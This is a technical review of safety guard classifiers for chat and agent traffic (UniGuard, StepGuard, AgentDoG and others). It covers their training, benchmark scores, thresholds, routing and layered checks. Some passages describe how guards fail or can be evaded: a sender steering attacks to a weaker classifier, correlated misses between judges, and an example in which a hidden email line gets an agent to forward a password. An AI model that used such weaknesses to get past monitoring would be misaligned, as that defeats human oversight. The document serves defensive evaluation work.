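OmniGuard uses similarities that already exist in the main model's representations. With UniGuard, published in October 2026, Pham and colleagues instead trained a guard to represent different formats similarly. They presented each of 1,000 safety cases as a prompt, a reply, a conversation and two kinds of agent trajectory, and fine-tuned a small guard on all five. Its average F1 on three unfamiliar benchmarks rose from 23.6 to 68.7, but on two of them, flagging every item would have raised F1 almost as much.

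StepGuard, from August 2026, combines whole trajectories and single tool calls, two formats that matter for agents. Its training examples match each other more closely than UniGuard's do, and its results are easier to interpret because they include accuracy as well as F1.

### Specialized guards outside their own format

Each of UniGuard's three test benchmarks has a specialized guard. One of them, *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,000 simulated agent runs that average nine turns and about 4,000 tokens. In some runs, a risk enters early and takes effect several turns later. The specialized guard for this format, AgentDoG, judges whole trajectories.

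*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduced PolicyGuardBench. Each of its roughly 60,000 items pairs a written rule with a list of actions by a web-browsing agent, and the guard decides whether the agent broke the rule. A rule might forbid clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. PolicyGuard-4B is the specialist guard for this task.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced DynaBench, which has 543 test items that each combine a chatbot conversation with a company's policy. The median policy has 10 rules, and a typical rule bans discounts. The specialist for this benchmark is the DynaGuard model.

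The table shows F1, with calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is missing for Claude and GPT-5.2 because their interfaces did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate it.

| Guard | Built for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and replies | 7.3 (38.9) | 59.5 (32.3) | 13.2 (41.3) |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Prompts and replies | 9.8 (49.2) | 4.3 (41.4) | 56.7 (39.5) |
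| Qwen3Guard 4B | Prompts and replies | 8.3 (35.0) | 8.0 (37.6) | 70.4 (15.4) |
| AgentDoG-4B | Trajectories | 71.1 (33.6) | 60.6 (46.3) | 65.9 (44.7) |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Rules for web agents | 7.1 (45.0) | 87.6 (15.2) | 72.0 (8.2) |
| DynaGuard-4B | Rules for chatbots | 60.5 (22.0) | 59.3 (45.7) | 75.5 (19.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General use | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
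| UniGuard 0.6B | Several formats | 66.4 (7.9) | 64.8 (10.0) | 74.9 (5.9) |

PolicyGuard has an F1 of 87.6 on its own benchmark and 7.1 on ATBench, although both contain agent runs. This may be partly because PolicyGuard was trained to compare actions with a written rule, and ATBench doesn't supply one. F1 fell much less when the website changed but the format stayed the same. When Wen and colleagues left one of five websites out of training, F1 on that website averaged 90.9, compared with 93.2 on the websites used in training.

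UniGuard has the lowest calibration error on all three benchmarks, though it doesn't have the highest F1 on any of them. Its average F1 of 68.7 is higher than AgentDoG's 65.9 and Claude's 66.7, but lower than GPT-5.2's 75.1. This is a good result for a model with 600 million parameters, if F1 is a fair measure here.

### Five formats on a shared theme

Pham and colleagues took the prompts and replies for their 1,000 cases directly from four public datasets, using scores from a language model to select both easy and difficult cases. A version of GLM-4.7-Flash without safety training wrote the conversations and trajectories.

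| Format | Training examples | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 12% |
| Replies | 496 | 6% |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 12% |
| Single-agent trajectories | 3,992 | 47% |
| Multi-agent trajectories | 1,994 | 24% |

(A separate breakdown by type of failure adds up to 2,000 conversations, so one of the two counts is probably wrong.)

The published versions of a case differ much more than Pham and colleagues suggest when they describe the formats as views of the same safety case. One case starts with a user who asks how to do well in a work presentation and gets ordinary advice, which the dataset labels safe. In the single-agent version, a user asks for help deleting old presentation files and the agent deletes all of them, including a recent draft. In the multi-agent version, agents preparing slides ignore a warning that the data is confidential. In the conversation version,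 an assistant advises a startup founder to hide evidence of bias from investors.

These versions are all about presentations, but the harms differ because the researchers told the generating model to write "one new safety case" in the requested format and not to copy the source. They also told it to match the source's label, but here the original is safe and the three generated versions are unsafe. The trajectories are almost evenly split between safe and unsafe, so the researchers probably generated both kinds for each case.

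UniGuard therefore can't show that a guard has learned to recognize the same harm in several formats. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested this more directly by rewriting tool calls in different notation while keeping the action the same.

### The three training losses

UniGuard starts from Qwen3Guard 0.6B. During training, it minimizes the sum of three losses, each of which penalizes a different kind of error.

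The classification loss is −log p, where p is the probability the guard gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51. Ordinary guard training uses only this loss.

The contrastive loss concerns the guard's internal representation of each input, which UniGuard reduces to a vector z of length 1. Two inputs form a positive pair if they belong to the same case and have the same label. For an input i with positive partner p, the loss is

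L(i, p) = −log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ],

where a runs over the other inputs in the training batch and τ is a constant, set to 0.07. The product zᵢ·zₚ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The loss is small when an input is much more similar to its partner than to everything else.

Suppose the batch contains an unsafe trajectory, an unsafe conversation and a safe trajectory, all from the same case. At first, the unsafe trajectory has a similarity of 0.5 to the unsafe conversation and 0.6 to the safe trajectory, perhaps because the guard mostly represents the format. The loss is log(1 + exp(0.1/0.07)) = 1.64. If training raises the first similarity to 0.8 and the second stays at 0.6, the loss falls to log(1 + exp(−0.2/0.07)) = 0.06.

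A real batch has 32 inputs in 16 pairs, so each input has one partner and up to 30 others that the loss separates it from. Those others include unsafe inputs from different cases. Among unsafe inputs, the loss therefore pulls together only those with the same theme.

The calibration loss compares the guard's confidence on one input with how well it does on the partner. Let c be its confidence in its own verdict, and r the probability it gives to the correct label on the partner. The loss is

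L = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)².

If the guard is 95% confident about a trajectory but gives the correct label only 60% probability on the matching conversation, the loss is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. If the two figures are swapped, the loss is 0.1 × 0.30² = 0.009. The penalty for overconfidence is twice as large because an overconfident error goes through without review, whereas an operator can send an underconfident verdict to a human.

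This loss doesn't check whether the verdict on the first input is correct. A guard that is 95% confident in a wrong verdict pays nothing here if it gives the correct label 95% on the partner. The classification loss has to penalize that error. The total is

L = L(classification) + 0.3 × L(contrastive) + L(calibration).

### What each loss contributed

Pham and colleagues removed the contrastive and calibration losses separately and together. The table gives F1 on each of the three benchmarks, then the averages across them.

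| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average F1 | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| Classification | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 | 32.8 |
| Classification and calibration | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 | 8.4 |
| Classification and contrastive | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 30.0 |
| All three | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 | 7.9 |

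Ordinary classification training on the five formats accounts for 32 of the 45 points gained, and the contrastive loss accounts for the rest. The calibration loss does not improve F1, and without the contrastive loss it lowers average F1 by 7.5 points.

The form of the contrastive loss matters little, as long as it compares inputs case by case. A simpler rule, which trains the guard to make similar predictions on both members of a pair, gave an average F1 of 68.4, and a loss that compares one positive and one negative at a time gave 69.1. Pulling all safe inputs toward one point and all unsafe inputs toward another gave 49.6, which is worse than classification alone. Unsafe inputs may be too varied to represent as a single group.

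Pham and colleagues also checked whether each input's nearest neighbor belonged to the same case. It did for 3% of inputs in the base model, 18% without the contrastive loss and 43% in UniGuard. But all versions of a case share a subject, so a model that grouped inputs by subject could also do well on this test.

#### Calibration on unfamiliar formats

The calibration loss cut average calibration error from 30.0 to 7.9 points. Thermometer, an existing method that adjusts a guard's confidence after training, reached about 10.2, and the simpler temperature scaling reached 18.5. An operator could therefore get most of the calibration improvement by applying Thermometer to a guard without retraining it.

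Pham and colleagues tested whether UniGuard's confidence could be used to decide which items need human review. They chose a confidence threshold on held-out data from UniGuard's training formats, aiming to settle at least 80% of items automatically. On the three unfamiliar benchmarks, UniGuard settled 73% to 78%. The version without the calibration loss settled only 34% to 42%, which would have left human reviewers with about three times as much work as planned.

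The uncalibrated version had higher F1 on the items it settled, for example 87.5 compared with 75.0 on ATBench. But it settled fewer than half as many items as the calibrated version, and presumably the easiest ones, so its higher F1 doesn't show that it is a better judge. Comparing the two at equal coverage would show which ranks its verdicts better.

#### Prompts and replies

Training on trajectories only slightly reduced UniGuard's performance at classifying prompts and replies. Its average F1 was 78.5 on four prompt benchmarks, compared with 78.9 for the base model, and 77.5 on four reply benchmarks, compared with 77.8. The largest loss on any benchmark was 1.0 point, and calibration barely changed.

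This is useful evidence for operators who want to extend an existing guard to agents, but the fine-tuning was light. It added about 8,500 examples to a guard already trained on more than a million prompts and replies. Training on much more agent data might change the guard's older abilities more.

### Removing one format at a time

An appendix reports F1 after leaving each format out of the training data.

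| Format removed | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Drop in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | |
| Prompts | 66.2 | 64.7 | 74.7 | 0.2 |
| Replies | 66.0 | 64.5 | 74.8 | 0.2 |
| Conversations | 66.3 | 64.4 | 74.8 | 0.2 |
| Single-agent trajectories | 62.4 | 60.5 | 73.8 | 3.2 |
| Multi-agent trajectories | 63.1 | 63.2 | 73.8 | 2.0 |

Performance drops noticeably only when the agent formats are left out of training. Pham and colleagues conclude that trajectories teach the guard to connect safety labels with patterns of behavior. But single-agent trajectories make up nearly half of the training set and replies only 6%, so the drops partly reflect how much data each test removed. Removing the same number of examples each time would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the amount of data.

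The experiment also never removes both agent formats together. When it removes single-agent trajectories, the guard still trains on 2,000 multi-agent ones, which contain the same kinds of tool calls. A version trained only on prompts, replies and conversations would show whether detection transfers from chat to agents. ATBench does not test this, because its logs are new to UniGuard in style but come from a format it has already trained on.

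UniGuard's main training data contains no written rules like those in PolicyGuardBench. When Pham and colleagues added training examples based on that benchmark's rules, F1 on PolicyGuardBench rose from 64.8 to 70.3. F1 rose by only 0.1 points on ATBench and 0.4 on DynaBench, so learning to apply one kind of rule barely helped on the other tests.

### Comparison with a guard that flags everything

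F1 can be high for a guard that has learned nothing. If a share p of the items is unsafe, a guard that flags every item has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so

F1 = 2p/(1 + p).

A guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 66.7 when half the items are unsafe. On ATBench, where 497 of the 1,000 trajectories are unsafe, it would get 66.4, the same as UniGuard. On PolicyGuardBench, where 42.4% of items are violations, it would get 59.5, compared with 64.8 for UniGuard. Averaged over these two benchmarks, UniGuard's training raised F1 from 7.0 to 65.6, while flagging everything would give 63.0.

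On DynaBench, UniGuard's score of 74.9 is higher than a guard would get by flagging everything, unless violations make up more than about 60% of the test. The improvement on DynaBench was also much smaller, at 18 points.

By the same calculation, Llama Guard 3's score of 59.5 on PolicyGuardBench is what a guard would get by flagging every input, and Wen and colleagues confirm that it labeled nearly all inputs the same way. DynaGuard and AgentDoG also score within about a point of that figure. In the original ATBench results, Llama 3.1 8B has an F1 of 61.9, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the UniGuard study, but its accuracy is 45%, which is worse than random guessing.

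Even AgentDoG, the best specialized guard on ATBench, scores less than five points higher than a guard that flags everything. The precision and recall that Li and colleagues report imply that it caught 89% of unsafe trajectories and flagged about 61% of safe ones. Few operators could let a guard with that many false alarms block actions.

UniGuard's F1 of 66.4 on ATBench is compatible with any accuracy from about 50% to 75%. A guard that flags every trajectory as unsafe would get the same F1 with about 50% accuracy, and one that catches half of the unsafe trajectories without any false alarms would get it with about 75%. A low calibration error doesn't rule out that UniGuard flags everything, because a guard that called every trajectory unsafe with 50% confidence would have a calibration error of only 0.3 points.

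The test with a confidence threshold is better evidence that UniGuard can distinguish safe from unsafe trajectories to some extent. Its F1 was 75.0 on the 73% of ATBench items that it settled automatically, and would have stayed near 66 if its confidence were unrelated to the correct answer. AUC or a false positive rate would measure how well it distinguishes them.

Some of UniGuard's other results are harder to interpret for the same reason. Versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 67.1 and 66.8 on ATBench. Pham and colleagues infer that the structure of the training data matters more than model size. But F1 would also stay near 66 at any model size if all three versions flagged most trajectories.

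### Pooled training against separate guards

UniGuard's results don't measure how much training on several formats together helps, because Pham and colleagues trained no single-format guards on the same data. The specialized guards in the first table are larger than UniGuard, start from different base models and were trained on different data. Kim's study of conversation layouts did compare multi-format and single-format training on the same data.

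A router that sent each of these three benchmarks to its specialized guard would get an average F1 of 78.1, compared with 68.7 for UniGuard and 69.2 for its 4-billion-parameter version. However, unlike UniGuard, PolicyGuard and DynaGuard trained on data from the same sources as their own tests. The comparison therefore shows how much familiar training data helps, but is weak evidence about the effect of pooling.

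Hoover and colleagues ran a fairer comparison while developing DynaGuard. They trained the same Qwen3-4B model on ordinary safety data, on DynaBench, or on an even mixture of the two, and finished each run with the same amount of reinforcement learning. The safety data came from four public datasets, and they rewrote each label as a simple policy, such as a ban on harmful content. The table gives F1 on WildGuard's test set and on DynaBench.

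| Training data | WildGuard | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 | 33.9 |
| 40,000 safety examples | 79.6 | 33.3 | 56.5 |
| 40,000 DynaBench examples | 68.0 | 75.4 | 71.7 |
| 20,000 of each | 77.2 | 66.7 | 72.0 |
| 40,000 of each | 74.5 | 71.8 | 73.2 |

Training on DynaBench transfers to WildGuard much better than training on the safety data transfers to DynaBench. DynaBench training gave 70% of the improvement on WildGuard that the safety data gave, while the safety data gave only 14% of the improvement on DynaBench that DynaBench's own data gave. DynaBench covers thousands of different rules, so a guard trained on it has to use the policy. The rules in ordinary safety data nearly always concern familiar harms, so a guard trained on that data can mostly ignore the policy.

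Pooling lowered scores on both tests. With 40,000 examples of each kind, the pooled guard scored 5.1 points below the safety-only guard on WildGuard and 3.6 points below the DynaBench-only guard on DynaBench. Two separate guards with a perfect router would average 77.5, compared with 73.2 for the best pooled guard.

Hoover and colleagues recommend the mixture because it gives the best average for a single model. That is reasonable for anyone who can run only one guard, since pooling lowers scores only modestly. The size of that drop may be imprecise, though. Doubling the pooled data lowered the WildGuard score from 77.2 to 74.5, an odd result that suggests differences of two or three points could be noise. The two kinds of data are also more alike than prompts and trajectories are, because both consist of chatbot exchanges with a policy attached.

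### StepGuard: whole trajectories and single steps

An agent guard can review a completed run, or it can check each tool call before the agent executes it. Checking calls beforehand prevents harm instead of just recording it, but it requires a different judgment, because the guard has to decide whether the next action is safe even if something suspicious has already appeared in the run. AgentDoG and its successor, described in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), both judge completed runs.

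In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard for both uses and tested it on three trajectory benchmarks, including ATBench, and two sets of single steps. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built the step sets from runs in AgentDojo, where the attacks are prompt injections, and AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful. They also trained TS-Guard, a specialist for single steps. The table gives averages in percent.

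| Guard | Trajectories, accuracy | Trajectories, F1 | Steps, accuracy | Steps, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the base model | 70.5 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 69.2 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 74.1 | 77.8 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| TS-Guard | 71.5 | 58.4 | 84.0 | 79.9 |
| StepGuard | 83.0 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 83.3 |

AgentDoG and StepGuard start from the same base model. AgentDoG's training raised F1 on trajectories by 14.5 points and lowered it on steps by 8.1. Accuracy on steps fell much more, from 79.3% to 52.5%.

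The cause is a large increase in false alarms. In the AgentDojo set, 352 of 1,220 steps are unsafe. The base model caught about 62% of the unsafe steps and flagged 3% of the safe ones, while AgentDoG caught nearly all the unsafe steps but flagged about 65% of the safe ones. These rates are calculated from accuracy and F1. In the AgentHarm set, where half of the steps are unsafe, AgentDoG's F1 of 66.6 is slightly below the 67.1 that flagging every step would give.

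A plausible explanation is that AgentDoG was trained on labels for whole trajectories. A trajectory is labeled unsafe if the agent does something harmful at any point, so the label doesn't show which step was harmful. A guard trained on such labels may learn to react to a risky situation, and then flag a harmless step because an earlier tool output contains an injection.

#### Four versions of one situation

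In StepGuard's training data, many safe and unsafe examples differ only in the decisive action. For each scenario, software generates an unsafe run, then keeps everything before the first harmful action and writes two safe continuations. A fourth run uses the same tools for an ordinary task.

In the earlier example of an email that contains an injection, the runs could look like this:

| Version | What the agent does |
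|---|---|
| Unsafe | Reads the email and forwards the password as the hidden line instructs |
| Refusal | Reads the same email and declines to forward the password |
| Safe alternative | Reads the same email, points out the suspicious line and summarizes the rest |
| Ordinary use | Sends a file to a colleague because the user asked for it |

The email is the same in the first three versions, so its presence can't predict the label. The last version teaches the guard that sending files isn't harmful in itself. Kale and Vishwanath's matched negatives are similar, but they remove or replace the injection, while StepGuard's examples keep it and change the agent's response. UniGuard's versions of a case share only a subject, so they help the guard less in learning what makes one of them unsafe.

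Every action has its own label. The training set contains 3,500 single steps and 3,500 whole trajectories, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. All the data is synthetic too. The filters rejected 69% of the generated groups in one large batch.

Zheng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 examples, after which it was 91% accurate on unsafe examples but only 69% accurate on safe ones. They then used reinforcement learning, with extra weight on whichever class had lower accuracy. For example, if a guard is right on 70% of safe examples and 90% of unsafe ones, and the target is equal accuracy, the safe examples get a weight of about 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4.

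Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the weighting raised accuracy on safe examples from 75.3% to 78.4% and lowered it on unsafe ones from 88.3% to 86.4%. The effect was clearer when an agent was carrying out tasks. In AgentDojo, the agent completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks, up from 85.3%, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

#### Does training on steps help with trajectories?

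In one ablation, Zheng and colleagues measured a pooling gain directly by training one version of the guard without labels for intermediate steps and one with them, on the same number of examples. Adding the step labels raised average accuracy on the three trajectory benchmarks from 80.4% to 83.8%, and F1 from 82.0 to 83.4. Pooling therefore seems to have helped with trajectories even without extra examples. A step label marks where a run went wrong, which may help the guard more than another whole run with a single label.

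The gain is small compared with how much the scores vary between training runs. In a separate check for overlap with the benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues removed 186 of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples and trained again. Average F1 over four benchmarks hardly changed, but the score rose by 4.2 points on one step set and fell by 3.6 on the other. They repeated the main evaluations only on the same trained model, so their small error bars don't include variation between training runs. They also don't report results for a guard trained on steps alone, so we don't know how much training on several formats improves the scores on steps.

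StepGuard's advantage over AgentDoG is too large for that kind of noise to explain, and it also appears on data from another source. On 100 runs from an NVIDIA dataset, which the researchers labeled by hand, StepGuard was 82% accurate and AgentDoG 57%. With so few runs, StepGuard's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 73% to 88%.

Training StepGuard on some sources of risk also improved its accuracy on others. Zheng and colleagues trained one version on only two sources, harmful user requests and indirect injections. On ATBench trajectories with the other six sources, such as malicious tools and corrupted tool outputs, it was 74.9% accurate. A version trained on all eight sources scored 76.8%, and the base model scored 49.6%.

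#### What content guards still do better

Guards for prompts and replies did better than most agent guards on the AgentHarm steps, where Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 82.3, compared with 75.2 for StepGuard. On the AgentDojo steps, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of only 26.1, compared with 93.0 for StepGuard. In AgentHarm, the harm is already clear from the user's request, which is the kind of content Llama Guard was built to judge. In AgentDojo, the request is harmless, and the guard has to detect that an action follows instructions from someone other than the user.

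Zheng and colleagues suspected that StepGuard had trained on too few openly harmful requests, so they added to its reinforcement learning stage 1,000 examples of harmful intent from the data behind ProGuard, a content guard. This fairly small addition raised StepGuard's F1 on the AgentHarm steps, which test for harmful requests, by 7.8 points to about 83, matching Llama Guard. Its F1 on the AgentDojo steps, which test for injections, fell by only 0.2 points.

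## What pooling changes in a deployment: thresholds, routing, shared failures and updates

A pooled classifier needs thresholds that suit every format, and separate classifiers need a reliable way to send each item to the right classifier. Either design can perform well on average while failing badly on a rare format such as agent trajectories.

### One threshold for every format

Suppose an invented service screens a million safe items with one pooled classifier and one threshold.

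| Format | Safe items | False positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 900,000 | 0.4% | 3,600 |
| Tool outputs | 90,000 | 5% | 4,500 |
| Trajectories | 10,000 | 19% | 1,900 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

The overall rate of 1% looks acceptable, but the classifier flags almost one in five harmless agent runs.

The operator could instead set a threshold for each format that flags 1% of its safe items. The total would still be 10,000 false alarms, but 9,000 would be prompts and only 100 would be trajectories.

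Recall would change too. Suppose the scores for safe and unsafe items in each format follow bell curves of equal width, with means three standard deviations apart. The shared threshold then catches 64% of attacks in prompts, 91% in tool outputs and 98% in trajectories, while the separate thresholds catch 75% in each. Separate thresholds therefore catch more attacks overall only if most attacks arrive as prompts.

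The operator can set a different false positive rate for each format. A missed attack in an agent run may do more damage than one in a chat, so the operator might accept a 5% rate on trajectories. That would raise recall on them from 75% to 91% and add only 400 false alarms.

If the classifier's score is an accurate probability p that an item is unsafe, the operator minimizes expected cost by flagging it when

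p > F/(F + M),

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01. Formats with the same costs can then share a threshold, even if their false positive rates differ. They need separate thresholds if the costs differ, or if a score of 0.3 means one thing for a prompt and another for a trajectory.

#### Llama Guard 4 in English and other languages

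Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on model replies, and its published figures show how much a shared threshold can matter.

| Input | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% |
| One image | 41% | 9% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% |

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these figures put safe and unsafe items about 1.7 standard deviations apart both in English and in other languages. The model's apparent weakness at detecting harm in other languages would then come from the threshold. Loosening it to flag 11% of safe items in those languages would raise recall there to about 68%. The estimate is rough because the published rates are averages over harm categories or languages. The same calculation gives only 1.1 standard deviations for single images, so a new threshold wouldn't fix the low recall on those.

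Llama Guard writes its verdict as text, but an operator can still adjust its threshold. Microsoft's model description, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, explains that the probability of the first output token can serve as the "unsafe" score. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, reports that F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 for both Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, well below the usual 0.5. The best threshold for F1 depends partly on the share of unsafe items in the test, so an operator can't assume that 0.1 will suit their own traffic.

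### Thresholds on new traffic

A threshold can fail on new traffic even when the format stays the same. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal activations. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of the curated instructions in Dolly, one detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real user prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the model. Thresholds transferred better, though still imperfectly, between collections of real prompts. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts from one public chat collection flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of those from another.

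Changing the format as well can make the error much larger. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports on guardrails that compare texts for similarity. A threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 15 of 192 from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. The experiment changed both together, so it can't show which was responsible. The original false positive rate may also have been above zero, because a classifier with a true rate of 1.5% would flag none of 192 harmless replies about 5% of the time.

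Resetting a detector's threshold with unlabeled traffic from the new setting helps only partly. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors of hijacked agents in application areas left out of training. One detector's false positive rate rose from 12–32% in familiar areas to 50–72% in new ones. Resetting its threshold with 200 unlabeled runs reduced the average rate to 22–31%. But for another detector, the same method lowered recall to 12–27% in an analysis where 2% of runs were attacks.

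Unlabeled traffic contains attacks, so the share of items flagged isn't the false positive rate. If 2% of the traffic is attacks and the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of it, recall can't exceed 50%, however good the classifier is.

Thresholds are also harder to measure for rare formats. Estimating a 1% false positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,500 safe items. In the invented service, that is about 1% of the prompts but nearly all of the trajectories. A margin of 0.5 points takes about 1,500 items, which may be more realistic for trajectories.

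### Sending each item to the right classifier

Separate classifiers have their own thresholds from the start, but they add a routing step. In a second invented example, the trajectory classifier catches 90% of attacks in trajectories and the prompt classifier catches only 8% of them. The router sends 2% of attack trajectories to the prompt classifier by mistake. Overall recall is

0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 8% = 88.4%.

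The loss is under two points if routing errors are random. But a sender who can control the routing can send every attack to the weaker classifier, which lowers recall to 8%. A test on ordinary traffic would not show this drop.

The safest router identifies an input's format from facts the sender can't change, because a router that guesses the format from the content is easier to mislead. For example, text returned by a mail reader is a tool output, whatever it looks like, because the operator's software fetched it with that tool.

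Some items mix formats, such as a prompt into which a user has pasted an email. The operator can run both classifiers on such an item and flag it if either one does. Recall is at least as high as the better classifier's, but each item needs an extra call and there are more false alarms. If 5% of items need both checks, the number of classifier calls rises by 5%.

A pooled classifier may need routing too. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that the input to Llama Guard 4 must leave out the model's reply when classifying the user's message, and include both messages when classifying the reply. If software requests the wrong classification, the result can be correct but apply to the wrong message.

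### What suppliers pool and what they separate

OpenAI and Meta both pool formats but keep some kinds of risk separate. Microsoft also separates attacks by where they come from.

OpenAI uses one moderation model to check text and images in both inputs and outputs, including tool-call arguments and the text that tools return. The model dates from 2024 and is based on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). A separate classifier, open only to approved organizations, checks images for child sexual abuse material.

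Even so, the shared model doesn't check everything in every format. Seven of its 13 harm categories, including hate and harassment, work only on text. If a developer submits an image alone, the model returns a score of 0 for these categories, which is easy to mistake for a finding that the image is safe. OpenAI's moderation also skips the names and descriptions of tools, so an operator who connects tools written by strangers needs another way to check that text.

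Meta has one model for harmful content, Llama Guard 4, and another for attacks. *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes small classifiers that give jailbreaks and prompt injections the same "malicious" label, whereas the previous version had a separate label for injections. One label is simpler, but "forward this file to Anna" can be an ordinary request in a prompt and an attack in a web page. Prompt Guard 2 takes only a string of text, so the operator has to account for where the text came from, perhaps with a stricter rule for tool outputs.

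Prompt Guard 2 has a 512-token limit, so Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments, and false alarms then add up across them. If errors are independent, keeping the false-alarm rate for a ten-segment output at 1% requires a rate of about 0.1% per segment, so long and short outputs need different thresholds.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields has two checks that developers turn on separately. According to Microsoft, one scans the user's input for attacks by the user. The other scans both the user's input and tool responses for instructions hidden in documents, so it can cover a pasted email. Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI* (2024) mentions a new model for detecting these hidden instructions, so the two checks did not share one model at launch.

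Separate settings make it possible to leave a format unchecked by accident. In an example from Microsoft, a developer sets violence detection for a model's inputs and outputs, then gives an agent using that model its own guardrail. The agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's, and because it has no violence setting for tools, nothing checks tool calls or tool responses for violence. (The same documentation describes the "Low" setting as flagging the most content and also as the "least restrictive", so developers should test what each setting does.)

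For false positives, Microsoft advises users to log detections without blocking and to consider exempting trusted sources from document scanning. The first option isn't available for agents, because their guardrails can't log a detection without also blocking it. The second needs care, since a trusted mailbox can still contain emails from strangers.

### When two checks miss the same attack

Many deployments run more than one check on each item and block it if any check flags it. In a third invented example, two checks each have 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

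| Checks | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 80% | 1% |
| Two with independent errors | 96% | 1.99% |
| Two with identical errors | 80% | 1% |

The second check catches 16 more attacks in every hundred if its errors are independent of the first's, and none if they are identical. Most real pairs fall in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for the share of attacks that both checks miss:

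m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. In the example, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. With a correlation of 0.43, the pair misses about 11% of attacks, and recall is 89%.

That correlation is realistic for two language models doing the same job. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of these, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. In contrast, 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and a judge, about what independent errors would give.

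A check's own score is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to the others. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions referred to a human as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. The rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection they were not written for. No attacker in this study adapted to the checks, and someone who knows the rules could write an attack that avoids them.

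Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards and found that estimates based on each safeguard alone were too optimistic about false alarms as well. These estimates predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%.

Neither study compared a pooled classifier with separate ones. A pooled classifier that checks a prompt and later the tool output has two chances to stop an attack, but it may miss the attack both times for the same reason. Separate classifiers with the same base model and training data could also miss the same attacks. Yang's results suggest that adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another similar model. Anthropic also found this when it combined a probe with a text classifier.

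### Cost and speed

A pooled classifier has to be large enough for trajectories, its hardest format, which makes short prompts more expensive to check than they need to be. According to Groq's *Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Groq charges $0.04 per million tokens for that small classifier, while DeepInfra charges $0.18 for Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4.

Suppose the million items in the first example average 53 tokens per prompt, 500 per tool output and 1,000 per trajectory. Llama Guard 4's instructions and category list add roughly 200 tokens to every call, about four times the length of an average prompt. At the prices above, running it on everything would cost about $54. Using Prompt Guard for prompts and tool outputs, and Llama Guard only for trajectories, would cost about $6.

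The cheaper option also does less, because Prompt Guard detects only attacks, not harmful content in general. At either price, paying an engineer to maintain a router could easily cost more than the tokens, unless traffic is very heavy. An operator with its own hardware also has to keep a separate trajectory classifier loaded for 1% of its traffic.

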